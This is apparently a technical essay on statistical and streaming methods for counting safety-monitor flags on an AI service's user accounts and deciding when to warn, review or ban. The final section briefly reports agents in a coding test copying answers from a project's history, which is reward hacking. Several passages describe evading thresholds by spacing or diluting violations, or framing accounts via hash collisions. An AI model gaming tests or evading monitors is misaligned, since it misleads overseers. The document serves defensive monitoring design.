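| Catch every account with at least | Counters needed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flags | about 100,000 | 2 MB |
| 21 flags | about 500,000 | 10 MB |
| 5 flags | about 2 million | 40 MB |
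| 2 flags | about 5 million | 100 MB |
| 1 flag | 10 million | 200 MB |

Catching every account with more than 20 flags takes about 500,000 counters, a twentieth of the exact table. Lowering the threshold to five flags raises that to a fifth of the table, and at one flag there is no saving. A better algorithm of the same kind could at most halve the number of counters, because Metwally and colleagues proved that any deterministic method with one counter per listed item needs at least half as many as Space-Saving to guarantee the same error.

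Servers can run Misra–Gries separately and merge their lists. According to Wikipedia's *Misra–Gries summary*, the merged list is at least as good as one built from the combined stream.

### Count-Min

*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the Count-Min sketch, which estimates the number of flags for every account, not only those on a short list. The sketch is a grid of counters with *d* rows and *w* counters in each row. Each row has its own hash function, which turns an account's identifier into a position that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. When a flag arrives, the sketch adds one to the account's counter in every row. To estimate an account's total, the provider takes the smallest of that account's counters.

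Here is a grid with two rows of three counters after the same ten flags.

| | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A and C: 6 | B and E: 3 | D: 1 |
| Row 2 | B and D: 3 | C: 1 | A and E: 6 |

The estimate for C is 1, the smaller of its two counters (6 and 1), which is correct. The estimate for A is 6 instead of 5 because A shares its counter with other accounts in both rows. E has one flag, but its estimate is 3. Other accounts can only add to a counter, so Count-Min never undercounts.

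The provider chooses an error parameter ε and a failure probability δ, which determine the size of the grid:

*w* = *e*/ε and *d* = ln(1/δ), both rounded up

where *e* is about 2.718. For any one account, the overcount is then at most ε × *n* with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is short. On average, other accounts add no more than ε × *n*/*e* to a given counter. The chance that they add more than *e* times this average is at most 1/*e*, and the chance that they do so in all *d* rows is at most (1/*e*)ᵈ, which is no more than δ.

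For 10 million flags, an error parameter of one in a million and a failure probability of 1%, the grid needs 5 rows of about 2.7 million counters, which take 54 MB at 4 bytes each. The possible overcount is 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 flags, which is too large for a rule that acts on five violations.

The bound covers unlucky cases, so typical errors are smaller, but they are still too large. Suppose each of the 10 million flags falls on a different account, so there are no repeat offenders. Even with good hash functions, collisions would make about 3% of these accounts, or roughly 320,000, appear to have five or more flags.

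Ten times the memory reduces the bound to one flag, and then practically none of those accounts would appear to have five. But the sketch would then take 544 MB, more than the exact table, and still give less accurate counts.

The possible overcount also grows with the total number of events in the stream, including those unrelated to the account. The 54 MB sketch could overcount an account by 10,000 if the provider fed it 10 billion ordinary requests. Misra–Gries with 500,000 counters could undercount an account by 20,000 on the same stream. The provider should therefore run the monitor first and count only flagged events.

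Count-Min has two advantages that may justify its extra memory. If servers use the same hash functions, a provider can merge their sketches by adding the grids. It can also subtract a flag that a reviewer has overturned, which Misra–Gries cannot do. *Optimally detecting uniformly-distributed ℓ2 heavy hitters in data streams* (Velusamy and Yu, 2025) explains that Misra–Gries uses as little memory as possible for streams that only grow. Count-Min needs more by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the stream's length, and no method that handles deletions can avoid this.

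### Recounting before action

The provider should use a sketch to choose which accounts to recount, and act only on the exact counts. In Misra and Gries's method, a first pass through the data finds candidates, and a second counts how often each one occurs. For 10 million flags, the second pass reads only short records of accounts and times, so it takes very little computation.

Count-Min doesn't store account identifiers, so the provider has to keep its own list. Whenever a flag arrives, the provider can check that account's estimate and add the account to the list if the estimate has reached five. The estimates are never too low, so the list will include every account with at least five flags. The recount then removes accounts that were listed only because collisions raised their estimates. The final list has no counting errors, although the flags themselves may still be wrong.

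The recount is possible only while the flag records exist. If a provider keeps a sketch for 90 days but deletes everything else after 30, it can't check most of the period. The provider can solve this by keeping a small record of each flag for longer than the transcript.

### Smaller counters and distinct accounts

Making each counter smaller also saves memory. In *Counting Large Numbers of Events in Small Registers*, Morris describes a program at Bell Labs that had to count many kinds of event with only 8 bits for each. An ordinary 8-bit counter can't count past 255, and his counts went far beyond that.

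Morris's solution was to store roughly the logarithm of the count. The counter starts at 0, and each new event raises its value *v* by one with probability (*a*/(*a* + 1))ᵛ, where *a* is a constant. A stored value of *v* stands for

*a* × ((1 + 1/*a*)ᵛ − 1) events

With *a* = 30, a stored value of 100 represents about 766 events, and about 4% of further events raise it. The largest value represents about 130,000 events. The estimate is within 24% of the true count in 95% of cases, and counts of 0 and 1 are exact.

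Counting violations per account rarely requires Morris's counter. An ordinary 8-bit counter is exact up to 255, and a sensible provider will act long before an account reaches that number. At a true count of five, Morris's counter has a standard error of about 0.6, enough to put some accounts on the wrong side of a threshold. It would be more useful for counting an account's total requests, which can run into millions and where an error of 24% matters much less.

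A plain counter records the total number of flags but not how many separate accounts they came from. If 10,000 flags for one behaviour come from 400 accounts, the average is 25 per account and repeat offenders are likely, but if they come from 9,000 accounts, most of the accounts have only one. The number of accounts that sent the same prompt also matters when linking accounts.

HyperLogLog, which Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, in *HyperLogLog*, introduced, estimates the number of distinct items. It relies on rare patterns in hashed identifiers. A hash is a string of bits that look like coin tosses, so only about one identifier in 16 has a hash that starts with 0001. If the longest run of leading zeros so far is three, the stream has probably contained something like 16 different identifiers. Repeated flags on one account don't affect this, because the same identifier always has the same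 hash. The full method is:

1. Hash the account identifier.
2. Use the first few bits to choose one of *m* small registers.
3. In the remaining bits, find the position of the first 1, and store it in the register if it is larger than the value already there.
4. Estimate the number of accounts as α × *m*² / (the sum of 2^(−*M*) over all registers), where *M* is a register's value and α is a correcting constant, about 0.72 when *m* is large.

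HyperLogLog's typical error is 1.04/√*m*, where *m* is the number of registers. With 2,048 registers, it can count more than a billion distinct items to within about 2% using 1.5 kB. Servers can merge their results by taking the larger value of each register.

HyperLogLog suits a provider that wants to count the accounts behind each of millions of prompt templates. But a plain list of 16-byte identifiers takes less than 1.5 kB until it has more than about 90 accounts, so a provider could keep exact lists for most templates and switch to HyperLogLog only for the popular ones. HyperLogLog doesn't store which accounts it has counted, so the provider must go back to the log to identify them.

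### Windows and decay

A count that never expires treats five flags in an afternoon the same as five flags over three years. Resetting counts each month is an easy fix, but an account with three flags on 31 January and three on 1 February then never has a count above three. A sliding window that always covers the latest 30 days would count all six.

Sliding windows also find new offenders sooner. *Memento* (2018), a paper about network traffic, considers a new source that sends at twice the rate needed to trigger detection. A sliding window detects it after half a window length, while fixed intervals take 0.6 to 1.0 window lengths. With a 30-day window, the delay is 15 days for a sliding window and 18 to 30 days for fixed intervals.

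For a rule of five flags in 30 days, the provider can count exactly by storing the times of each account's last five flags. After each new flag, the provider checks whether the oldest of the five is less than 30 days old. At 4 bytes per time and 16 bytes per account identifier, 10 million accounts take 360 MB.

With Count-Min, the provider can keep a separate sketch for each day and add up the last 30, which takes 1.6 GB at 54 MB per sketch. Other methods use less memory. *Nearly Optimal Distinct Elements and Heavy Hitters on Sliding Windows* (2018) credits Datar and colleagues with a pioneering one, the exponential histogram, which groups older events into larger and larger blocks and drops each block when it expires.

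Much of this research uses a different kind of window, which *Tight Bounds for Heavy-Hitters and Moment Estimation in the Sliding Window Model* (2025) defines as the *W* most recent events, however long they took to arrive. If a provider adopts a more sensitive monitor that doubles the number of flags per day, a window of 10 million flags covers half as many days, so an offender's earlier flags expire sooner even though the written rule hasn't changed.

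Users can also stay under any threshold that applies to a time window by spacing out their violations. Someone who commits one violation every eight days never has more than four in 30 days, so they can commit about 45 a year without triggering the rule.

Exponential decay reduces this problem. Each account has a score, and when a flag arrives *t* days after the previous one, the provider updates it:

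new score = old score × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + 1

Here *h* is the half-life, the time in which a flag loses half its weight. The provider needs to store only the score and the time of the last flag. With a half-life of 30 days, five flags in one day give a score of almost exactly 5. The offender with one violation every eight days passes 5 on his eleventh, after 80 days. But someone who offends once every 30 days never gets above 2, so a threshold of 5 will miss him. A longer half-life would catch him, but it would also make false flags count against innocent accounts for longer.

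### When offenders choose the events

The error bounds for most sketches assume that nobody chooses events in response to the sketch's output. That is a poor assumption when the provider bans people based on that output. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe an attacker who spreads out his traffic after a network operator blocks some of it as suspicious. He also learns something about the sketch's random choices from each block, and the usual guarantees fail once he can use that knowledge.

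An attacker can inflate someone else's count in a Count-Min sketch, though he can't hide his own flags, because the estimates are never too low. If he knows the hash functions, he can search on his own computer for identifiers that share the victim's counter in each row. With the 54 MB sketch above, he would have to try a few million, which takes very little time. He then triggers the monitor with those identifiers. The attack is hard if the provider assigns account identifiers, but easier if it is counting prompt templates, which users write. Keeping the hash functions secret helps, and an exact recount would clear the victim.

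Misra–Gries makes no random choices that an attacker could learn and exploit, and its error bound holds for any stream. An attacker can still try to push an account off the list by flooding the system with flags on many other accounts. With 500,000 counters, an account with 25 flags is certain to keep its counter until the total reaches 12.5 million flags. If there are already 10 million, the attacker needs at least 2.5 million more to have any chance of removing the account, and the provider should notice a flood of that size.

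Memory chips offer some evidence of how such counters perform against real attackers. In a RowHammer attack, repeatedly reading one row of a chip's memory can corrupt neighbouring rows. Defences count how often each row is used and intervene when the count gets too high. In *SoK*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48 such defences and found that many used Misra–Gries, Count-Min or a closely related algorithm, sometimes without their designers realising it. Manufacturers' undisclosed defences used as little hardware as possible, and researchers defeated them with carefully chosen access patterns. Designs that combined counters with random sampling had typically been tested only against known attacks, and attackers often broke them later. Kim and colleagues class the Misra–Gries designs as having a deterministic guarantee, which is a good reason to prefer that method where offenders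 can experiment.

Some sketches remain accurate even when an attacker responds to their output. They need fairly little memory for streams that only grow, because the reported answer can change substantially only a limited number of times. One approach keeps several sketches and switches to a fresh one after each large change. Deletions are much harder to handle. For statistics such as the sum of the squared counts, Woodruff and Zhou report that no small sketch that servers can merge by addition stays accurate against such an attacker, though exact counts do. This limit matters in practice because a provider deletes flags whenever an appeal succeeds or a window moves on.

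### Private counts and named offenders

Counts of violations are sensitive even without the transcripts. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person or event from a published result. Two logs that differ in a single event must produce any given result with almost the same probability. In formal terms, for any set of results *Z* and any two such logs *X* and *X′*,

P(result from *X* is in *Z*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result from *X′* is in *Z*) + δ

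Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The parameters of a Count-Min sketch are also called ε and δ, but they are different quantities.

Holland explains that one extra event can change which items appear on the list, so the list can reveal that the event occurred even if random noise is added to the counts. His private version of Space-Saving therefore keeps some extra counters, adds noise to all of them, and publishes only the items whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. The threshold is high enough to hide items whose presence on the list might depend on one event.

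This protects only a single flag, not a whole account. A user with 50 flags may still appear by name, because removing one flag hardly changes the count. The noise distorts small counts more. With ε = 1, the standard noise for such counts would make an account with three flags appear to have at least five about 7% of the time, and an account with exactly five appear to have fewer than five half the time.

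A stronger form of privacy, which hides whether an account was in the log at all, would make enforcement impossible. If all of an account's events were removed from the log, an algorithm that names only accounts it finds there could not name that account. By the formula, the algorithm can then name the account from the real log with probability at most δ, which is usually tiny, however many violations the account has.

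A provider could use differential privacy to publish which prompt templates are common across thousands of accounts, or to share such a list with other companies. But to decide whom to ban, it needs exact counts linked to named accounts, and it has to protect those counts in other ways, such as restricting which staff can see them.

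## Deciding when repeated flags justify action

Even with an exact count of an account's flags, a provider must still decide how many justify a warning, a review or a ban. The simplest method is a strike rule, under which the provider acts on every account that reaches a fixed number of flags. For example, Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which is software for building medical chatbots, blocks a user after several problematic prompts in a short period. An administrator can lift the block.

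### How fixed strikes punish heavy use

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages, its errors are independent, and the provider bans any account with three flags. An innocent user's chance of being banned then rises with the number of messages they send.

| Messages sent | False flags expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | about one in a million |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
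| 1,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 88% |

Under a fixed limit on flags, an occasional user is unlikely to lose an account wrongly, but a business or agent that sends 170 messages a day probably will within a month. Raising the limit protects heavy users but makes it harder to catch light users who break the rules. To give a user with 5,000 messages the same one-in-a-million risk of a wrongful ban, the provider would have to wait for 20 flags. Someone who sends only 20 messages would then have to break the rules in every one to get caught.

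Heavy use alone can also look suspicious. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that repeated requests or very frequent calls can trigger a temporary account block.

### Rates instead of counts

Dividing an account's flags by its messages is an obvious improvement on counting flags. Good evidence for this comes from network security, where attackers scan a network by trying many addresses to find machines they can break into. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Jung, Paxson and colleagues studied connections to two research laboratories. The share of addresses where a visitor's connection failed sharply separated scanners from other visitors. The number of failed connections did not, because some scanners were fast and others slow. Most visitors had a failure rate near 0% or near 100%, and the known attackers were mostly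 at the high end.

AI logs are unlikely to divide so neatly, because an offender may also send hundreds of harmless messages. Someone with 20 flags could even use a script to send 20,000 messages to bring his flag rate down to 0.1%. A provider should therefore look at both the number of flags and the rate, as Microsoft does in a dashboard that shows business customers the number and share of abusive requests from each of their users.

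The rate also needs to be compared with the rate expected from an innocent user who sends the same kinds of requests. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes how English hospital monitoring compares the number of deaths with the number expected, and a provider can do the same with flags. Kramár and colleagues' probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of innocent security questions. At those rates, an innocent user who sends 100 of each should expect about 7.4 flags, so eight would be unremarkable. An innocent user who sends 200 ordinary coding requests should expect 1.4, and eight or more would happen by chance in only about one in 10,000 such accounts.

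### Shrinking small samples towards the average

Flag rates are unreliable for new accounts. A user whose second message is falsely flagged has a flag rate of 50%, higher than almost any offender's. Shrinkage corrects this by pulling each account's rate towards the average, most strongly for accounts with few messages.

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to do this. It assumes that each account has its own underlying flag rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which the provider estimates from the whole log. The shrunken rate is

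(*a* + flags) / (*a* + *b* + messages)

This is the rate the account would have if it had started with *a* flags in *a* + *b* messages. When the underlying rates vary less between accounts, *a* + *b* is larger and the estimate is pulled more strongly toward the average rate. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 999, the average rate is 0.1%.

| Account | Raw rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flag in 2 messages | 50% | 0.2% |
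| 5 flags in 100 messages | 5% | 0.55% |
| 5 flags in 5,000 messages | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 flags in 5,000 messages | 5% | 4.2% |

The new user no longer tops the list, but the second account, with five flags in 100 messages, now looks only mildly unusual, which is a weakness of the method. The curve describes a population in which rates vary gradually and practically nobody has a rate of 5%. If offenders are a separate group, their flags will look like bad luck among innocent users.

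A provider that expects a group of offenders should ask whether an account's flags fit an offender or an innocent user better. If 5% of an offender's messages are flagged, compared with 0.1% of an innocent user's, then five flags in 100 messages are about 2.6 million times as likely for an offender as for an innocent user. Even if only one account in 100,000 belongs to an offender, the odds are about 26 to 1 that this account does. Shrinkage is a poor basis for a ban, though it's useful for ranking accounts and showing staff sensible rates.

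### Weighting by severity

Counting every flag equally treats spam as seriously as an attempt to make a weapon. When monitoring for abuse on its Azure cloud service, Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, such as when a user keeps trying to jailbreak the model. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes the company's tool for business customers, which gives each user a score that combines the results of several monitors with different weights.

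Weighting flags by severity can mix up how harmful a violation would be with how likely it is that one occurred. Suppose a spam flag counts 1, a weapons flag counts 10, and the provider bans accounts at 10. If a tenth of false flags are for weapons, the innocent user with 5,000 messages has a 39% chance of getting at least one and being banned. A weapons flag is no more likely to be correct than a spam flag just because a real weapons request would do more harm.

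It is better to leave the evidence unweighted and require less certainty before acting on severe violations. For some, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, one confirmed instance is enough to justify action. A single flag for such a violation should go straight to a reviewer, and the provider may suspend the account during the review.

### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding between two explanations as evidence arrives. Factories used it for quality control so that inspectors could stop testing as soon as the answer was clear.

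For an account, the two explanations are that it is innocent, with flag rate *p*₀, or offending, with flag rate *p*₁. The score starts at zero, and each message changes it:

- a flag adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)
- an unflagged message adds ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is negative

An account's score is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely its record would be if the account were offending than if it were innocent. If 0.1% of an innocent account's messages are flagged and 5% of an offending account's are, each flagged message adds 3.91 to the score and each unflagged message subtracts 0.05.

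The provider chooses an error rate (the chance of flagging an innocent account) and a power (the chance of catching an offending one). These set two limits:

upper limit = ln(power / error rate)

lower limit = ln((1 − power) / (1 − error rate))

For a false-positive rate of one in a million and 90% power, the limits are 13.7 and −2.3. Three flags add 11.7 to the score, which is too little to reach the upper limit. Four add 15.6, which is enough even after the deductions for 38 unflagged messages, so the score reaches the upper limit if there are four flags in the first 42 messages. Five flags are enough if they come within the first 121. If an account's first 46 messages draw no flags, its score reaches the lower limit and the test classifies it as innocent. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 82 messages for an offender and 50 for an innocent user.

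Jung and colleagues explain why these limits work for any pair of flag rates. An offender is at least *e*^13.7, or about 900,000, times as likely as an innocent user to produce any given record that reaches the upper limit. The same ratio holds when the probabilities of all such records are added up, so an offender's chance of being flagged is at least 900,000 times an innocent user's. Since an offender's chance can't exceed 1, an innocent user's is at most about 1.1 in a million.

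Jung and colleagues applied the test to scanning, assuming that 80% of an innocent visitor's connections succeed and 20% of a scanner's do. They aimed to flag no more than 1% of innocent visitors and catch at least 99% of scanners, so four failures in a row were enough to flag a visitor. At the larger laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the existing system had found, after four attempts on average, while the existing system waited for 20 addresses. The test also flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently innocent machines, or 1.2%, and 29 of those were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users. Shared accounts are likely to cause the same problem in AI logs. They acknowledge that their evaluation was nearly circular, because they used failure rates to decide which of the unlabelled visitors were scanners.

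The test's accuracy depends on how well its two flag rates match real accounts. With the rates above, the score tends to rise for accounts that draw flags on more than about 1.3% of messages and fall for the rest. The test will usually clear an offender who keeps his rate at 1%. A security professional whose innocent questions draw flags 6.7% of the time will almost certainly be classified as an offender, because neither rate matches hers and the offender rate is closer.

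The choice of comparison group can greatly affect when a test raises an alarm. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies Wald's method to deaths among the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

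### CUSUM for accounts that change

Wald's test clears an account and stops when the account's score falls to a lower limit, but the account keeps sending messages. If the provider removes that limit and lets the score keep falling, an account with 5,000 unflagged messages ends up at about −251. Someone who stole the account could then trigger 67 flags in a row without reaching the upper limit.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

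new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + change for this message)

Page introduced the method in 1954. It adds up evidence over time, so it can detect a small, lasting change much faster than a method that judges each observation alone, according to lecture slides from the University of the Aegean. With the same limit of 13.7, four flags within 42 messages now raise an alarm no matter how old the account is.

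The drawback of CUSUM is a weaker guarantee. It limits only how often false alarms occur, because every innocent account would raise one if it lasted long enough. With these settings and independent errors, an innocent account sends at least 900,000 messages on average before a false alarm. A provider that handles a billion innocent messages a day could therefore get up to 1,100 false alarms a day.

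A provider can also set *p*₀ to the account's own past flag rate. A security professional whose rate has always been 5% would then trigger no alarm unless that rate rose. This baseline works for stolen accounts and people who turn to misuse later, but it fails for anyone who has offended at a steady rate since opening the account.

### E-values for continuous checking

Ordinary significance tests produce too many false positives when a provider keeps checking. A test with a 1% error rate, run daily on that day's messages, has a 97% chance of flagging an innocent account at least once in a year. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes the general problem that p-values lose their guarantees if the decision to stop testing depends on the data.

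E-values keep theirs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the gambler starts with 1 and bets against the account's innocence. With the flag rates above, a flag multiplies the money by 50 and an unflagged message multiplies it by 0.951. For an innocent account, the average multiplier is

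0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × 0.951 = 1

so the gambler expects to gain nothing. Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses in the same way, then limits how often he can get rich:

P(the winnings ever exceed 1/α) ≤ α

If the provider acts only when the winnings exceed one million, an innocent account has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever triggering action. Reaching that threshold again takes four flags close together. The bound holds even if the provider checks after every message, stops whenever it likes, or multiplies in new evidence that it collected because the earlier evidence looked suspicious. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that Fisher's method for combining p-values is invalid in that last case.

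| Method | What it detects | Guarantee for an innocent account |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | Which of two flag rates fits better | About a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful flag each time the test runs |
| CUSUM | A rise in the flag rate | At least 900,000 messages on average before a false alarm |
| E-values | Strong evidence against innocence | At most a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful flag, ever |

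All three guarantees assume that an innocent account's chance of a flag is at most 0.1% on every message, whatever happened before. For the security professional, whose flag rate is 6.7%, the average multiplier is about 4.2 instead of 1, so the gambler gets rich even though the professional has done nothing wrong.

The lifetime guarantee also makes e-values conservative. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a provider can reduce the limit if it commits in advance to a maximum number of observations, but may lose the guarantee if it continues past that maximum. Like Wald's score without a lower limit, the winnings shrink to almost nothing on a long-standing account, which makes later misuse hard to detect. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* mentions a variant called e-detectors, which look for changes as CUSUM does.

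Two papers already use e-values to monitor AI systems. *E-valuator* (2025) applies them to the steps of an agent's run to warn early that the run will fail. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that its strict alarm threshold of 1/α keeps errors within the promised rate at every step, while a threshold set from past runs raises more alarms but can let errors exceed that rate. Neither paper counts violations by a user, though the calculation would be the same.

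### Testing millions of accounts at once

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* suggests that a false alarm probability of 5% may be reasonable for most hospital monitoring. But at that rate, a provider with 10 million innocent accounts would get 500,000 false alarms.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alerts when a system runs many tests. The English hospital monitoring system had an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, but it tracked 122 types of diagnosis and procedure at 135 hospital trusts, which makes 16,470 tests. Chance alone could therefore produce about 17 alerts a year, or 49 over three years. The system raised 255 alerts in that time, so up to 19% of them could have been due to chance.

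The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. Suppose a provider wants to keep the chance of wrongly acting on even one of 10 million accounts below 5%. It then acts on an account only if its p-value (the chance that an innocent account would look at least this bad) is at most 0.05 / 10,000,000, or 5 in a billion. This raises the upper limit in Wald's test from 13.7 to 19.0. Five flags are then enough only if they come within 15 messages, and six only if they come within 94, so the provider will take longer to catch slower offenders.

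The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of innocent accounts among those flagged. The provider chooses a rate *q*, ranks the *m* accounts from the smallest p-value to the largest, and finds the last rank *k* at which the p-value is no greater than *k* × *q* / *m*. It then flags every account up to that rank. The table shows the five most suspicious of 1,000 accounts, with *q* at 10%.

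| Rank | P-value | Limit at this rank | Bonferroni at 10% | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | No flag | Flag |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.0003 | No flag | Flag |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 0.0004 | No flag | Flag |
| 5 | 0.00200 | 0.0005 | No flag | No flag |

The account at rank 3 misses its own limit, but the procedure flags it because the account at rank 4 passes.

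With 10 million accounts and 100 flags, the limit is one in a million, which is 200 times looser than Bonferroni at 5%. About 10 innocent accounts would be flagged by chance, or 10% of the flags. A version for e-values, eBH, also works when evidence on different accounts is related, for instance because many people copied the same prompt. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds on eBH to test AI models for unwanted behaviour.

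A false discovery rate of 10% is an average across all flagged accounts, so the chance of innocence can be higher for some of them. If the evidence is overwhelming for 60 of 100 flagged accounts, the 10 innocent ones are all among the other 40, where the chance of innocence averages 25%. The person with the weakest evidence against them has the strongest reason to complain, and the average rate does not protect them.

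An innocent person's risk of being flagged depends on how many other people offend. If 10,000 crude spam accounts appear overnight, the limit for flagging an account loosens by a factor of about 100, and the procedure flags more than 1,000 innocent accounts instead of 10. The false discovery rate is still 10% because correct flags increase too. A provider can reduce this effect by running the procedure separately for each kind of violation, but for bans, the provider should also set a maximum error rate per account.

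### When the same mistake repeats

The calculations so far mostly assume that false flags are independent. But a teacher who gives a class on computer security might paste the same piece of malware into a chatbot every morning. The monitor wrongly flags it for the same reason each time, yet Wald's test still adds 3.91 to the teacher's score for every flag, so the teacher may be over the limit by Thursday.

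In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations from a public dataset for hostility towards chatbots. Of the user messages that their word list or a moderation classifier flagged, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier flagged message. The 6,403 flags for jailbreaks came from 2,199 different texts. These repeats may come from different people who copied a popular prompt, so these figures do not measure how often one person repeats a flagged message.

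Even a tiny correlation matters on a busy account. If any two messages on the same account have correlation ρ in whether they draw a false flag, the variance of the number of flags in *n* messages grows by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ

With 5,000 messages and a correlation of 0.001, the variance of the flag count is multiplied by 1 + 4,999 × 0.001, or about six. The expected number of flags is still five, but the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 5.5. For an account with 20 messages, the factor is only 1.02, so a provider that checks its error rates on light users will not notice the problem.

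This correlation raises the probability of extreme counts by much more than sixfold. The beta-binomial model used earlier, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 999, has almost exactly the same correlation, because some innocent users have higher flag rates than others. Under that model, an innocent account with 5,000 messages has a 2.6% probability of reaching 20 flags. If the errors were independent, the probability would be about one in three million. A limit of 20 flags, which seemed safe under independence, would therefore ban about 26,000 of every million such users.

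The easiest remedy is to count repeats of the same mistake only once. Jung and colleagues did this by ignoring repeated connections to the same address. A provider can do it by grouping identical or nearly identical prompts, but an offender who finds a working jailbreak will also repeat it. The provider should therefore keep the total number of flagged prompts as a measure of possible harm and use only the distinct ones as evidence of guilt.

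A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes. Zeng and colleagues' two detectors, a moderation classifier and a word list, rarely flagged the same messages. Among the checked messages that only the classifier flagged for harassment, 8.1% were hostile toward the chatbot, compared with 35.0% of those the word list also flagged. But about 39.5% of the word list's own flags were correct under a somewhat different definition, so requiring both detectors to agree may have added little to using the word list alone. Both detectors agreed on only a tenth of the word list's flags, so a provider that required agreement would miss many hostile messages.

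Reading the context can often settle the matter at once, because the teacher's conversations are full of lesson plans. Developers can also build context into the software. Three of the false positives in Jung and colleagues' test were machines that only replied to connections from inside the laboratory, and the researchers suggested listing such machines to avoid this mistake. A provider could likewise record why a reviewer cleared a flag and stop counting later flags with the same cause.

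### Setting the threshold from costs

The one-in-a-million error rate used above is arbitrary. A provider can choose a better threshold by comparing the cost of missing an offender with the cost of a wrongful flag. If *P* is the probability that an account is offending, acting on it is worthwhile when

*P* > cost of a wrongful flag / (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a miss)

If wrongly banning someone is 20 times as bad as missing an offender, *P* must exceed 95% to justify a ban. With one offender per 100,000 accounts, that requires a likelihood ratio of about 2 million, or a score of 14.5 in Wald's test. An account that just reaches the earlier limit of 13.7 has a *P* of about 90%, which isn't enough. If the violation is so dangerous that a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the provider should act once *P* reaches 1%.

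A lower threshold is justified for milder actions because mistakes do less harm. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company may send requests that look like risky security work to a less capable model, and affected users can regain access to the stronger one. For some of its models, OpenAI may also limit access temporarily while it reviews suspicious activity.

A human review is milder still. If finding an offender is worth 200 reviews, the provider should review any account with a probability above 0.5%, which two flags within 33 messages are enough to reach. Far more accounts may qualify than its staff can read, so the number of reviewers often sets the threshold in practice. Suppose that the day's suspicious accounts fall into three groups:

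| Probability of offending | Accounts | Offenders among them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 |
| 5% | 440 | 22 |
| 0.2% | 9,500 | 19 |

With 200 reviews a day, the provider reads the whole first group and 140 accounts from the second. It finds about 61 of the 95 offenders and also reads the accounts of 139 innocent people. With 500 reviews, it finds 76 offenders. The next 500 reviews would find only one more, so hiring more reviewers makes sense only if finding one more offender justifies about 500 reviews, or if a better monitor can first sort the third group.

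When violations differ in severity, the provider should rank accounts by the probability of a violation multiplied by its harm. If harm is set at 100 for a weapons violation and 1 for spam, an account with a 2% chance of a weapons violation scores 2 and ranks above one with a 90% chance of spam, which scores 0.9. This method accounts for severity without treating a weapons flag as stronger evidence that a violation occurred.

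According to Qiyang, Microsoft's tool for finding abusive users can select either everyone whose score passes a threshold or the *N* users with the highest scores. Selecting the top *N* suits a review queue because it keeps the workload steady. It is a bad way to choose whom to ban because it selects *N* users even on days when nobody broke the rules.

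## Finding unusual behaviour that no rule describes

All the counts and thresholds so far depend on a monitor, and a monitor mostly finds the kinds of misuse its designers anticipated. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes some AI agents that, during a coding test, looked up the correct answer in the project's stored history and copied it. When the researchers showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as routine, and it recognised the problem only after they described the trick.

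Anomaly detection models ordinary behaviour, then ranks accounts, sessions or actions by how far they depart from it, so it doesn't require a description of the misuse. Someone still has to read the highest-ranked results to find out whether any involve prohibited behaviour.

### What to measure and what to compare it with

A provider can record every measurement below, except topic, without keeping the text of conversations. An unusual value for any of them may indicate misuse or have an innocent explanation.

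| Measurement | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Reselling access | A program that processes a large batch of files |
| Timing | A thief using the account at night | Travel or a new shift |
| Token counts | Extracting large amounts of data | Summarising long documents |
| Topic | A sudden interest in malware | A new job or course |
| Refusals | Searching for a jailbreak | Writing crime fiction |
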